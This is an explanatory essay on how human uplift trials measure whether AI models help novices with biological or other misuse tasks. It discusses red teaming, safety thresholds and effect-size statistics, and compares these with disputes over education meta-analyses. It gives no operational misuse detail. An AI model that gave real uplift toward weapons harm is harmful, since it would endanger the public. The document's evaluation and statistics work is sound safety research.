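# Pitfalls in human uplift studies, seen through disputes over educational effect sizes

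## What an uplift trial measures, and how effects are expressed

A human uplift study, or uplift trial, compares how well people perform a task with and without access to an AI system. Uplift is the difference in performance that access causes, relative to a stated control condition, which is whatever the comparison group may use instead (often the internet without AI tools). Most of these studies are randomised trials, which assign AI access by chance. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, so researchers can attribute a difference between them to the AI, allowing for chance variation. Most of the systems tested are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have run uplift trials on programming, legal work and customer service. In AI safety, they use the method more narrowly, to find out whether a model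 would help someone cause biological or cyber harm.

A weaker control condition, different participants or an easier test can each change the result of an uplift trial, even if the AI stays the same. Education researchers have argued about this problem for decades, because they also run trials on human performance and want to compare the results.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses of the word "uplift". Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, apply it to any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI safety institute has tied uplift studies to bad actors and real-world harm, and OpenAI has used the word for gains from one model version to the next. The word also suggests an improvement, although uplift as defined above can be zero or negative.

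### Why developers run trials when they have benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model works through alone. Benchmarks are quick and repeatable, and language models do very well on the ones in biology. But a developer worried about misuse wants to know what a person could do with the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons why a high score may not predict this. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, and still has to carry out the advice by hand.

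Red teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful material out of a model, leaves a similar gap. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, note that these exercises end when the material appears, and that testers rarely check what the same people could have managed with a search engine. Without that comparison, nobody knows how much the model added. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI.

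Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices in silico biology tasks, which are done on a computer with no laboratory work. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Testing the models alone showed that they often scored higher than the novices who were using them. A developer who used the models' own scores to predict novice performance would therefore often have guessed too high.

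Trial results affect release decisions through thresholds that developers set in advance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background produce chemical or biological weapons. Its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is the safety document that accompanies a model) lists uplift trials as one input to the company's risk assessment, along with automated tests, expert red teaming and outside assessments. The company may skip the trials for a model that does not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, since the result would be unlikely to change the assessment. Developers can also apply safeguards without a trial proving uplift. In its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that it could not rule out uplift at the level its policy was meant to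 catch, and it released the model under stricter safeguards called ASL-3.

Amazon's rule, by contrast, put the burden of proof on showing that uplift was material. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse, some with a pre-release model and some with ordinary web search. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant (hard to attribute to chance) and was at least 10% of the grading scale's range. Both conditions had to hold for people who planned with the model from the start and, separately, for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. Only the radiological plans met the rule. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its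 content filter before wider release, and the model was below the thresholds when retested.

The choice of rule matters a lot when a trial is small. An imprecise result leads to extra safeguards if the developer has to rule out uplift, but to none if someone has to demonstrate it.

Uplift trials of AI models are recent. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven AI developers, listed an uplift trial for only one of them, Anthropic, with groups of eight to ten people. European rules now encourage the others to run such trials too. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice asks providers to run state-of-the-art evaluations of each systemic risk they identify, and it lists human uplift studies, benchmarks and red teaming as examples.

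### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial from June to August 2025 that is a good example because the team published its design in unusual detail. The trial was the largest public one of its kind when Hong and colleagues reported the results in February 2026. It used wet-lab tasks, which people do by hand in a physical laboratory.

The team recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took the same four-hour course in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI. The internet group could use search engines, YouTube and online textbooks, and could read forums but not post in them. Firewalls blocked every known AI tool, including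 the AI summaries on search pages. The AI group had the same internet access plus frontier models (the most capable then available) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five laboratory tasks. Staff told them what to achieve but not how. The tasks represented parts of a longer workflow, constructing a virus from its genetic sequence, but the team used harmless materials and kept the steps separate. Before the trial began, the researchers publicly registered their primary outcome, which was completion of a core sequence of three tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and the production of a harmless virus. Registering the outcome in advance stops a team from trying several outcomes and reporting the most striking one.

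The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis kept them in their groups as non-finishers. If the researchers had dropped them, the groups would no longer have been formed by random assignment alone.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence. Of the 76 with only the internet, five did.

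### One result, several numbers

Those counts come to 5.2% and 6.6%. The simplest way to express the effect of AI access is as the difference in completion rates, which is −1.4 percentage points. Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of −9.9 to 6.9 points. The procedure used to calculate such an interval would capture the true effect in 95 of every 100 repetitions of the trial. Loosely, the interval contains the effects that fit the data reasonably well, and here those include a fair-sized harm and a fair-sized benefit.

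The risk ratio, which divides the success rate in the AI group by the success rate in the control group, is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter, and also with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. Only nine people finished, so a few individuals can change the result. Two more finishers in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18. The team's pooled estimate across tasks leaned towards a modest benefit.

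The odds ratio compares odds, the number who finish divided by the number who do not. That is 4/73 against 5/71, which gives 0.78.

The odds ratio and the risk ratio are nearly equal when success is rare but differ when it is common. In the cell culture task on its own, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, which gives a risk ratio of 1.25 but an odds ratio of about 1.8. Anyone who reads the odds ratio as a risk ratio will believe that AI made success 80% more likely, when the observed increase was 25%.

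Each measure leaves something out. A difference in percentage points doesn't show the starting level, so a rise from 1% to 3% looks the same as a rise from 50% to 52%, though the first triples the number of people who can do the task. A risk ratio doesn't show how many people are affected, and a tripling from one in a million still leaves almost everyone unable to do the task. The risk ratio also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. In the Active Site trial, it is 0.79 for successes but 1.01 for failures, which sounds like no effect. The odds ratio avoids this problem, because swapping success and failure only inverts it, but few people have a feel for odds.

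Many trials produce scores instead of a yes or no, and for scores researchers often report the standardised effect size, d. This is the AI group's mean minus the control group's mean, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. In a hypothetical trial, people with AI average 60 marks on a 100-mark test, people with the internet average 50, and the standard deviation in each group is 20, so d is 10/20, or 0.5. If the same test were given to people who were more alike, with a standard deviation of 10, and AI still added ten marks, d would be 1.0.

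Nor does d tell anyone how many people get over a bar. Take the first group again, assume that scores follow a bell curve, and set two different pass marks:

| Pass mark | Pass with internet only | Pass with AI | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 69% | 19 points | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 90 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 points | 2.9 | 3.1 |

The people, the AI and the value of d are the same in both rows. Someone who wanted to call the uplift large could quote the difference from the first row or the risk ratio from the second.

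Vaccaro and colleagues propose the ratio of assisted to unassisted performance as the main metric for safety work, partly because a ratio has no units and so, they argue, can be compared across tasks scored in quite different ways. This claim is too strong, because expert ratings, unlike success rates, have no true zero, and their ratio therefore depends on how the scale is numbered. Average ratings of 6 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 give a ratio of 1.5, but if the same graders number their scale from 1 to 11, the ratings become 7 and 5 and the ratio falls to 1.4. Amazon's rule, which uses 10% of the range, doesn't change with the numbering, but it depends on how much of the scale the graders are willing to use.

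The ratio also requires dividing by zero when nobody in the control group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the infinite result as evidence that the model has created a new capability, which calls for the highest level of scrutiny. That might be reasonable in a large trial, but if 5% of unassisted people can do a task, a control group of ten will contain no successes about 60% of the time. A single success in the AI group would then count as evidence of a new capability.

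### Three kinds of validity

A trial may produce a precise estimate of the wrong thing. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) sorts the threats to uplift trials under three headings long used in social science. Construct validity is the extent to which what a team did and measured matches the ideas it wants to draw conclusions about. Internal validity concerns whether AI access caused the gap within the trial. External validity is the extent to which the effect would hold for other people, settings and outcomes.

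The Active Site trial is strongest on internal validity. Participants were assigned to groups at random, and the assessors did not know which group each participant was in. Only four people in the internet group reported occasional use of AI tools, and excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

Construct validity is more debatable. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous project, so those who "completed the core sequence" did something easier than carrying out the whole project alone. The treatment, "access to AI", was also a changing set of models, because OpenAI and Anthropic released new ones in August and the AI group got them partway through the trial. The comparison is still fair, since everyone in that group got the new models at the same time.

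The result's external validity has weakened over time. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. They also report that such advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. A null result that came partly from the models' mistakes is weak evidence about models that make fewer of them. Hong and colleagues warned against reading their own figures as a worst case.

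*Principles and Guidelines* adds a heading for statistical strength, which would cover the wide intervals above. It also recommends that researchers be able to state a finding in one sentence that names the population, the kind of AI access, the comparison group, the period, and the effect with its interval. A claim that can't be stated this way usually goes beyond what the trial supports.

### What practitioners report

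Paskov and colleagues, most of them at RAND or at universities, studied what goes wrong in uplift studies in practice, because teams often leave awkward details out of their publications. They approached 53 people who had run uplift studies or were running one, and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. Two researchers coded each transcript separately and grouped the problems into themes. The interviews covered 16 studies, of which six were on biology and seven looked at misuse in some form. Sample sizes ran from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. That median should worry anyone who relies on these trials, because even with 153 participants, Active Site's trial had an interval for its risk ratio that ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

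The team identified nine challenges:

1. Measurement: a test can cover only some of the routes to a harmful outcome, and may not resemble the real task.
2. Control conditions: AI is now part of so many everyday tools that a realistic comparison group is hard to define.
3. Recruitment: researchers cannot enlist real attackers, and specialists are expensive.
4. AI literacy: people differ in how well they use AI, and their skill changes over time.
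5. Intervention fidelity: the developer may alter the model during the study, sometimes without notice.
6. Interference: people in the control group may use AI anyway, or pick up what others learned from it.
7. Expectancy effects: participants know whether they have the AI, and their beliefs about it may change how they perform.
8. Documentation: commercial secrecy and security concerns keep methods out of published reports.
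9. Interpretation: a result for one model at one moment says little about later models and more practised users.

Sixteen people is a small sample, though a large share of a small field. Only one of them worked at an AI company, which is a limitation because developers run many of the trials that bear on release decisions. The list is best read as a record of problems that experienced people have met, not as evidence of how often each one occurs or how much it shifts a result.

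Paskov and colleagues also judged how new each of the nine problems is, and rated only one, the model changing during the study, as specific to language models. The other eight have precedents in older trials, though the standard remedies are no longer enough for four of them. Paskov and colleagues conclude that uplift researchers draw far too little on fields with long experience of trials, such as medicine, psychology and economics.

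Education belongs on that list, and in some ways it is a closer match than medicine. A drug trial can give the control group a placebo and count deaths, which are measured the same way in any hospital. In an education trial, pupils and teachers know when they are using a new programme, much as participants in an uplift trial know when they have a chatbot. The comparison class carries on with whatever its school already does, which varies from school to school, and the researchers choose the test, which can be close to what the programme taught or far from it. Education researchers have run hundreds of randomised trials under these conditions, expressed the results in d, ranked them in league tables, and argued at length about whether the rankings mean anything. However, schools mostly want to raise the average, while biosecurity teams worry about the few people who might manage something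 very difficult with AI's help.

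## The dispute over pooled effect sizes in education

The American psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced d in 1962 to help researchers plan experiments. He was concerned that psychologists ran studies with too little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. Power depends on the number of participants, how strict the significance test is, and how large the effect is relative to the spread of scores. A researcher who can guess d can work out how many people to recruit. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs 26 people in each group if d is 0.8, 64 if it is 0.5, and almost 400 if it is 0.2.

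Researchers at the time had little to base such a guess on, so Cohen suggested some values. *On the misinterpretation of effect size* (Simpson, 2020) gives the originals as 0.25 for a small effect, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for large. Adrian Simpson, a professor of mathematics education at Durham University, thinks Cohen chose them by how noticeable a difference would be. By 1969 Cohen had changed them to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which researchers across the social sciences still use. *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (2020), by Matthew Kraft of Brown University, traces these values to a handful of laboratory experiments, mostly on undergraduates. Cohen recommended them only to researchers who had no better basis for a guess.

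Researchers had used d to design studies, but education researchers later used it to interpret results, a change Simpson (2018) describes in *Princesses are bigger than Elephants*. They had noticed that statistical significance is a poor guide to importance, because even a trivial difference becomes significant in a trial with enough pupils. They also had no common unit, since five marks on one test may be worth far more than five marks on another. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation seemed to solve both problems.

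### From a homework study to a league table

One of the rankings that followed included a small Canadian experiment from 1971. Gray and Allison gave some grade 6 pupils three twenty-minute homework tasks a week for four weeks, on fraction arithmetic. Other pupils at the same school, chosen at random, had similar lessons but no homework. On a test the researchers wrote, the homework group averaged 22.29 marks and the others 21.21. That gap of about one mark gives a d of roughly 0.45.

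In 1984 another team combined this study with others on homework in a meta-analysis, a statistical method that merges the results of several studies into one estimate. Analysts convert each result to d and then average the results, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), the UK government's designated centre for evidence on what works in schools, combined whole meta-analyses under broad headings in its Teaching and Learning Toolkit, which researchers call meta-meta-analysis, and compared the headings. Homework in primary schools had an effect size of 0.10. Seven meta-analyses on metacognition, which means teaching pupils to plan and monitor their own learning, gave an effect size of 0.62, and eight on behaviour programmes gave 0.25. The EEF also translated such figures into extra months of progress.

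*The misdirection of public policy* (Simpson, 2017) reports that a government white paper recommended the Toolkit to teachers, and that nearly two thirds of school leaders used it. The Toolkit's promoters hoped it would help schools decide how to spend £2.5 billion meant for disadvantaged pupils.

The best-known ranking is in John Hattie's book *Visible Learning* (2009), which drew on more than 800 meta-analyses. Hattie placed dozens of influences on achievement on a single scale of d, with feedback near the top and student control over learning near the bottom. The average of all the effects was 0.40. He treated this as a "hinge" and put anything above it in a "zone of desired effects". *Separating arguments from conclusions* (Simpson, 2019) reports almost 10,000 citations of the book.

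Some entries in *Visible Learning*, such as gender and sickle cell anaemia, are not things a school can choose to do. Others may owe their place to studies that only report correlations. In ASCD's *Interpreting Education Research and Effect Sizes*, a conversation with Hattie, Kraft pointed to an updated list of 252 influences in which classroom discussion ranked 15th and summer school 177th. If keener classes hold more discussions, discussion will look effective even if it doesn't help students learn.

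The 0.40 hinge also looks much too high for randomised trials. Kraft notes that many of the older studies behind such averages had small samples, weak designs and tests that closely matched what the pupils had been taught, all of which are associated with larger effects. From 2002 the US government paid for large randomised trials in schools, and the effects were far smaller. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis found an average of 0.06 across 141 trials funded by the American Institute of Education Sciences and by the EEF. The 0.40 average probably reflects how people used to do education research as much as what helps children learn.

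### Simpson's argument

Critics had complained since the 1980s that meta-analysis averages outcomes that have little to do with each other. Simpson objects to the unit itself, the effect size d. The formula for d uses the treatment group's mean, the control group's mean and the spread of scores, and researchers affect all three when they decide what the control group does, whom to recruit and what test to set. So d is a property of the whole study rather than of the treatment.

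Simpson compares d to the share of a photograph that its subject fills. A princess in a portrait may fill more of the frame than an elephant photographed from a distance, but nobody concludes that princesses are bigger than elephants. Averaging that share over thousands of portraits and thousands of wildlife pictures would still give the wrong answer, because portrait photographers stand closer to their subjects.

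Researchers can raise the effect size, d, in three main ways without changing the treatment. They can give the control group less, recruit participants who are more alike, or choose a test that is more precise or better fitted to the treatment. These are legitimate choices. A team that can recruit only sixty pupils needs the difference to stand out, and textbooks on research design recommend reducing other sources of variation for this reason. With a fixed number of participants, raising d is equivalent to raising power. Simpson suggests that "effect clarity" would have been a better name than "effect size".

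A clear difference can be trivial, as it would be if pupils were taught one foreign word and then tested on it. Simpson imagines the reverse, an excellent resuscitation course that gets a small d because the researchers tried it on people with very mixed experience, used a general first-aid test, and compared it with another fairly good course. A policymaker who relied on d might drop a course that saves lives.

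Simpson argues that these differences in design don't even out over hundreds of studies, because some topics give researchers much more freedom than others. Researchers studying feedback can work in a laboratory, give the control group no feedback, and write a test on exactly the material the pupils saw, while those studying behaviour programmes can't ethically arrange for a school to have no behaviour policy. A longer school day affects every pupil, and there is no obvious reason to try it only on a narrow group. The choice of test also varies by topic. In two meta-analyses of feedback, Simpson found that only nine of 68 effect sizes came from standardised tests (published tests written for general use), compared with 37 of 39 in two meta-analyses of early-years programmes.

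Averaging cancels out errors that are as likely to go one way as the other, but not an error that most of the studies share. Suppose programmes A and B are equally good, and each produces a d of 0.6 in a sensitive study and 0.3 in an ordinary one. If 80% of the studies of A are sensitive but only 20% of the studies of B are, the averages will be 0.54 and 0.36. Hattie's hinge falls between them, so A would count as worth having and B would not. Another thousand studies with the same mix of designs would make both averages more precise but would not bring them closer together.

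The factor of two in this example is realistic. Cheung and Slavin looked at 645 studies and found that effects were about twice as large on researcher-written tests as on standardised tests.

Two averages can be compared fairly only if the study designs are distributed in the same way in both collections, so it isn't enough for each to contain a variety. Simpson checked several pairs of meta-analyses that analysts had ranked against each other, and they did not meet this condition. In a meta-analysis on ability grouping, 82% of studies used standardised tests, compared with 48% in one on homework. The Toolkit's figure for setting and streaming came entirely from studies of low attainers, while its figure for metacognition came mostly from broader samples.

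So research design could decide the order of a ranking, but it is harder to say how far it did. The Toolkit gives 0.62 for metacognition and 0.25 for behaviour programmes. Even if every metacognition study had used the researchers' own test and every behaviour study a standardised one, halving the first figure to allow for this would give 0.31, which is still higher than 0.25. Differences in samples and control groups might account for the remaining gap, or metacognition might really be better. Simpson's claim that there is little obvious reason to expect d to correlate closely with educational influence seems too pessimistic. If the design stays fixed, a treatment that adds more marks will usually get a higher d. A ranking therefore contains some information about treatments, but it also reflects research methods to an unknown extent.

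Readers can make the same mistake with uplift trials. Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit from AI on in silico tasks, while the Active Site trial found no clear benefit in the laboratory. These two results alone don't show that AI helps with in silico biology but not laboratory work, because the trials also used different participants, models and measures of success. Neither team's headline figure is a d, which helps a little. Simpson accepts that results in their original units avoid the problems of dividing by the standard deviation, but they still depend on the control group and the test.

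### The defenders' replies

Steve Higgins and colleagues, who compiled the Toolkit, presented it as help with "making an initial choice between possible strategies". This is reasonable, since a head teacher has to spend the money on something, and a rough guide may well be better than following fashion or a sales pitch. In 2016 Higgins and Katsipataki also listed concerns about the method, including publication bias (studies with positive results are more likely to be published) and differences in how schools carried out the programmes.

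Simpson answered that listing an assumption is not the same as checking it. He is right, and the problem is worse than it may seem for a first guide, because a systematic error repeatedly steers schools towards topics that are easy to study. Schools cannot tell from the table which entries have benefited. Random errors would also make the guide unreliable, but they would not favour any topic. The Toolkit is still a useful way into the research on each topic, but its order of topics needs better support than its compilers gave it.

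Hattie replied to Simpson in an interview with the educator Ollie Lovell, who had both men on his podcast and wrote up the exchange. Hattie accepted that the choice of control group, sample and test can change d, but he thought it made little difference in practice. He said that most studies compare having a programme with not having it. He had searched for factors that altered the overall conclusions and found very few, and he thought most classes used a mixture of tests.

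Lovell checked the claim about control groups. From the phonics entry in the Australian version of the Toolkit, he took the first meta-analysis he could get and read the first two of its studies he could find online. One compared phonics with another programme, and the other compared it with ordinary lessons that already included some phonics. Two studies are a small sample, but they are some evidence against the view that control groups are mostly alike. There is more evidence about tests. Simpson found 14 meta-analyses in the EEF collection that clearly reported results by type of test, and only two of them had larger effects on standardised tests. On average, the effects on other tests were just under 40% higher.

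Hattie also gave Lovell an example that counts against his own position. He said that the measured effect size (d) of professional development for teachers had fallen steeply since about 1990, because the early studies looked at teachers' beliefs and later ones looked at pupils' results.

Hattie's other defence was that no critic had refuted his conclusions, such as the value of feedback. Simpson replied with an imaginary professor who argues that 1031 is prime because 31 is prime and adding 1,000 changes nothing. 1031 is prime, but the argument doesn't show it. Similarly, feedback may be one of the best things a school can offer, but the ranking would still be poor evidence for that. Hattie told Lovell that he had stopped ranking effects himself, and that people should attend to the story behind the numbers.

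Kraft's response is the most substantial, because he accepts most of the criticism and tries to find a way of judging effect sizes that addresses it. He proposes comparing an effect only with effects from broadly similar studies. For programmes that aim to raise school achievement, he collected almost 750 randomised trials that used standardised tests. The Center for Global Development, a research organisation in Washington, reports that the median effect was 0.10. Kraft divided the effects into thirds, which made anything below 0.05 small and anything above 0.20 large. He also wants policymakers to consider what a programme costs and whether it would work on a large scale.

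These benchmarks change how real programmes are rated. In studies that Kraft cites, intensive tutoring during the school day raised mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and free school breakfasts for everyone raised them by 0.09. Both effects fall well short of Hattie's hinge, but on Kraft's scale the tutoring effect is large and the breakfast effect is medium. Breakfasts might still be the better buy if they are much cheaper.

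Simpson objected to how Kraft had calculated the benchmarks in an earlier draft of the same work. He thought Kraft should have ignored minus signs, because if treatment A beats treatment B by some amount, then B trails A by the same amount, and it makes no sense to call one result large and the other small. He also thought Kraft should have left out trials that had not reliably detected any effect, much as a geographer working out the typical height of a hill would leave out grains of sand. In 271 effect sizes from the trials that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis studied, the average is 0.05 with signs and 0.09 without them. Among the 55 results that researchers might have counted as a detected effect, it is 0.20.

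Kraft has the stronger argument about which trials to include. A small trial reaches statistical significance only if its estimate is large, so an average of significant results exaggerates the true effects. It also hides how often programmes fail, which anyone choosing a programme would want to know. Kraft's main point in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (2023) is how common these failures are. He reports that 36% of the effects in randomised trials with standardised achievement tests were below 0.05. Whether to keep minus signs depends on what the trial compares. If researchers compare two rival textbooks, either one could be subtracted from the other, so the sign is arbitrary. If they compare a new programme with what schools already do, a minus sign means that the programme did worse than existing practice, and it would be odd to discard that information.

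Simpson's more serious objection is that Kraft still compares too broad a range of studies. Two trials that both use standardised tests can differ in their participants, their control groups, and how much of the test covers what the programme taught. Kraft lists most of these influences on effect size, but his benchmarks hold only some of them constant. The benchmarks can therefore show that a result is unusually large for a school trial, but not that one programme is better than another.

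An older approach is to correct each effect for the features of its study. Statisticians have formulas for some of these corrections, including one for samples whose participants are unusually alike. The formulas need details about the participants and the test that most published studies leave out, and Simpson doubts that anyone could devise a similar formula for control groups. Hunter and Schmidt, whose textbook sets out the method, admit that analysts normally cannot make all the adjustments. This objection looks decisive for the education literature, because nobody can now recover details that researchers failed to record decades ago. Uplift researchers have run far fewer trials and could still agree on what to report.

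Simpson, Kraft and Hattie all accept that a study's design changes d, and averaging does not remove a bias that most studies of a topic share. These two points are enough to rule out reading the published rankings as an order of merit. The open question is how similar two studies must be for a comparison to be worth making. Simpson would compare them only if their designs were practically identical, which almost never happens. That standard seems too strict. If there were good evidence that the differences between two designs could change d by a factor of two at most, those differences could not fully explain a tenfold gap between the results. Estimating such limits is difficult, but it requires much less information than correcting every study exactly.

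### The same problems in research on AI and learning

In May 2025 Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis of 51 studies on ChatGPT in education. They reported a large positive effect on learning performance, with g = 0.867, more than twice Hattie's hinge. (g is d corrected for small samples.) They recommended that governments promote the use of ChatGPT in schools and universities. Their journal, *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, belongs to the same publishing group as *Nature*, and its website recorded 492,000 visits to the article within a year.

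*Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, a critique by other researchers, listed errors in the data Wang and Fan had taken from the original studies, inconsistent reporting, and faults in the analysis. It recommended that the editors consider retraction. The journal retracted the article on 22 April 2026. According to GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026), the notice mentioned "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined the editor's confidence in its conclusions, but did not specify them. Much earlier, the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi had pointed out that 33 of the 51 studies had fewer than 35 students in the group that used ChatGPT, and that Wang and Fan had not assessed the quality of any of the studies.

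The retraction shows that the figure of 0.867 is unreliable, not that ChatGPT fails to help students. Correcting the errors would not have answered Simpson's objection. In NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh describes a separate check by Alyssa Lawson and colleagues of the studies behind this meta-analysis and another favourable one. In most of these studies, the ChatGPT and control groups had not received comparable teaching. A student who has ChatGPT and a better lesson plan may well learn more, but nobody can tell which was responsible. Lawson and colleagues also found that the meta-analyses had counted a wide variety of measurements as "learning outcomes".

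The problem extends beyond one paper. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, František Bartoš and colleagues gathered 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses of AI and learning, most of which had reported clear benefits. They found strong evidence of severe publication bias. After they adjusted for it, the average effect fell to 0.196, about a third of its former size, with a 95% credible interval from 0.000 to 0.323. A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data and the model. The average benefit could therefore be modest or close to nothing.

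The effects also differed enormously from study to study. Bartoš and colleagues estimated that the effect in a new study would probably fall between −1.521 and 1.908, a range called a prediction interval. If effects follow a bell curve, this interval implies that about four in ten would be negative. The average is therefore almost no help in predicting what AI will do in a particular classroom. Bartoš and colleagues looked for subgroups of studies with consistent benefits and found none. Studies published before 2023, when few students had access to a chatbot like ChatGPT, gave much the same results as later ones.

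Simpson's work suggests some caution about both findings. Part of the spread must come from differences in study design, so it would be wrong to read the whole interval as a range of benefits and harms from AI. Design differences could also affect the estimate of publication bias. When small trials report larger effects than big ones, analysts often suspect missing studies because they assume that small trials with unremarkable results went unpublished. But Simpson points out that researchers with few participants have good reason to choose sensitive tests and recruit people who are similar to one another, which would produce the same pattern even if every study had been published. To the extent that the adjustment relies on this pattern, it may be too large. The true average would then be above 0.196, but it would still be no better as a guide to any one case.

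Pooled estimates for a single school subject have not settled either. Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold (2026) keep a running meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics education. The first version, in January 2026, covered 15 studies and gave an effect of 0.31. The fifth covered 34 studies and gave an effect of 0.57, with no evidence of publication bias.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) covers both outcomes in programming. The distinction is essential for uplift research. A student who hands in better work with a chatbot's help may have learned nothing, which a teacher would count as a failure. A biosecurity team would care about the quality of the assisted work, because an attacker could keep using the chatbot throughout.

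## What the group without AI is allowed to use

Simpson uses two bean farmers to show why the control condition matters. One farmer puts a new fertiliser on one row of plants and nothing on another. The untreated beans grow to an average of 10 cm and the treated ones to 11 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm in each row, so d is 1. The other farmer compares a new fertiliser with manure. The beans average 10.5 cm with manure and 11 cm with the fertiliser, again with a standard deviation of 1 cm, so d is 0.5.

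Both farmers end up with 11 cm beans, but ranking the fertilisers by d would make one look twice as good as the other. Averaging the two results would give a d of 0.75, which isn't the effect of fertiliser compared with anything in particular. Switching from d to centimetres doesn't help, because the gains are still 1 cm and 0.5 cm.

### "Business as usual" in schools

The 1984 homework meta-analysis that included Gray and Allison's fractions experiment also included one study comparing enriched homework with ordinary homework and another comparing marking every question with marking a random half. It combined all of these into one average for "homework", though the last two studies had not tested whether homework is better than none. In one meta-analysis of feedback, the treatment in two thirds of the studies was telling people the correct answers. Simpson found that in other feedback meta-analyses,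 some of the control groups got the correct answers too, so the same teaching was the treatment in some studies and the control condition in others.

In *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Early Education Interventions*, Camilli, Vargas and colleagues (2010) analysed 123 studies of programmes for young children. Some studies had compared a programme with no programme, or with something unsystematic, while others had compared it with an alternative programme. Simpson reports that the average effect was over three times as large when the control group got little or nothing. The two sets of studies probably differed in other ways too, so the control condition may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is larger than the factor of two that Cheung and Slavin found for researcher-written tests.

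Many school trials compare a programme with "business as usual", which means whatever the control schools already do. In one study that Simpson cites, researchers taught pupils to evaluate their own work, while the control teachers carried on as normal, including with self-evaluation if they already used it. In a study of electronic portfolios, the only detail the published report gave about the control classes was that their teachers had received a small stipend. Business as usual also changes over time. If schools copy a successful programme, later trials of it will find smaller effects, because the control schools will already be using parts of it.

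### Were the ChatGPT groups taught differently?

*Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) examines the control groups in the studies behind two favourable meta-analyses of ChatGPT in education, one by Deng and colleagues and one by Wang and Fan that the journal later retracted. For each comparison, the paper checks whether both groups had the same kinds of teaching, the same amount of practice on material like the final test, and the same amount of time.

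The standard for matched teaching was fairly lenient. If ChatGPT gave students feedback, the control students only needed feedback of some kind, perhaps from a teacher. A comparison failed this standard if students with ChatGPT could look things up while the others had to solve the same problems with no help, because some other form of help might have worked just as well.

| | Deng and colleagues | Wang and Fan |
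|---|---|---|
| Comparisons checked | 63 | 46 |
| Clearly matched on teaching, practice and time | 6 | 3 |
| Clearly mismatched on at least one of them | 20 | 17 |
| Too little information to tell | 37 | 26 |

The two columns overlap, since 31 of Wang and Fan's 51 articles also appear in the other review. In most cases nobody can tell whether the research compared the groups properly, so Williamson's summary for NEPC, that most of it failed to, goes a little too far. Researchers described the control group less often than the ChatGPT group. In the Deng set, 20 comparisons had no real description of what the control students did, while nine had none for the ChatGPT students.

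Of the known mismatches in teaching, 18 of 19 in the Deng set and 16 of 17 in the other favoured the ChatGPT group. In 27 of the Deng comparisons, the ChatGPT students did significantly better on a direct test of learning, but Lawson and colleagues could confirm that the groups were comparable in only one of them. The other 26 results may be right, but they are poor evidence that ChatGPT itself made the difference.

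One remedy is to combine only trials with similar controls. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) does this in its survey of earlier work by leaving out trials whose control students had a human tutor or structured hints. But "no AI" can still cover very different conditions. In one trial from the survey, the control group were medical interns who had two weeks of ordinary bedside teaching, with the same cases and instructors as the ChatGPT group. The control interns had far more help than a student working alone on a worksheet.

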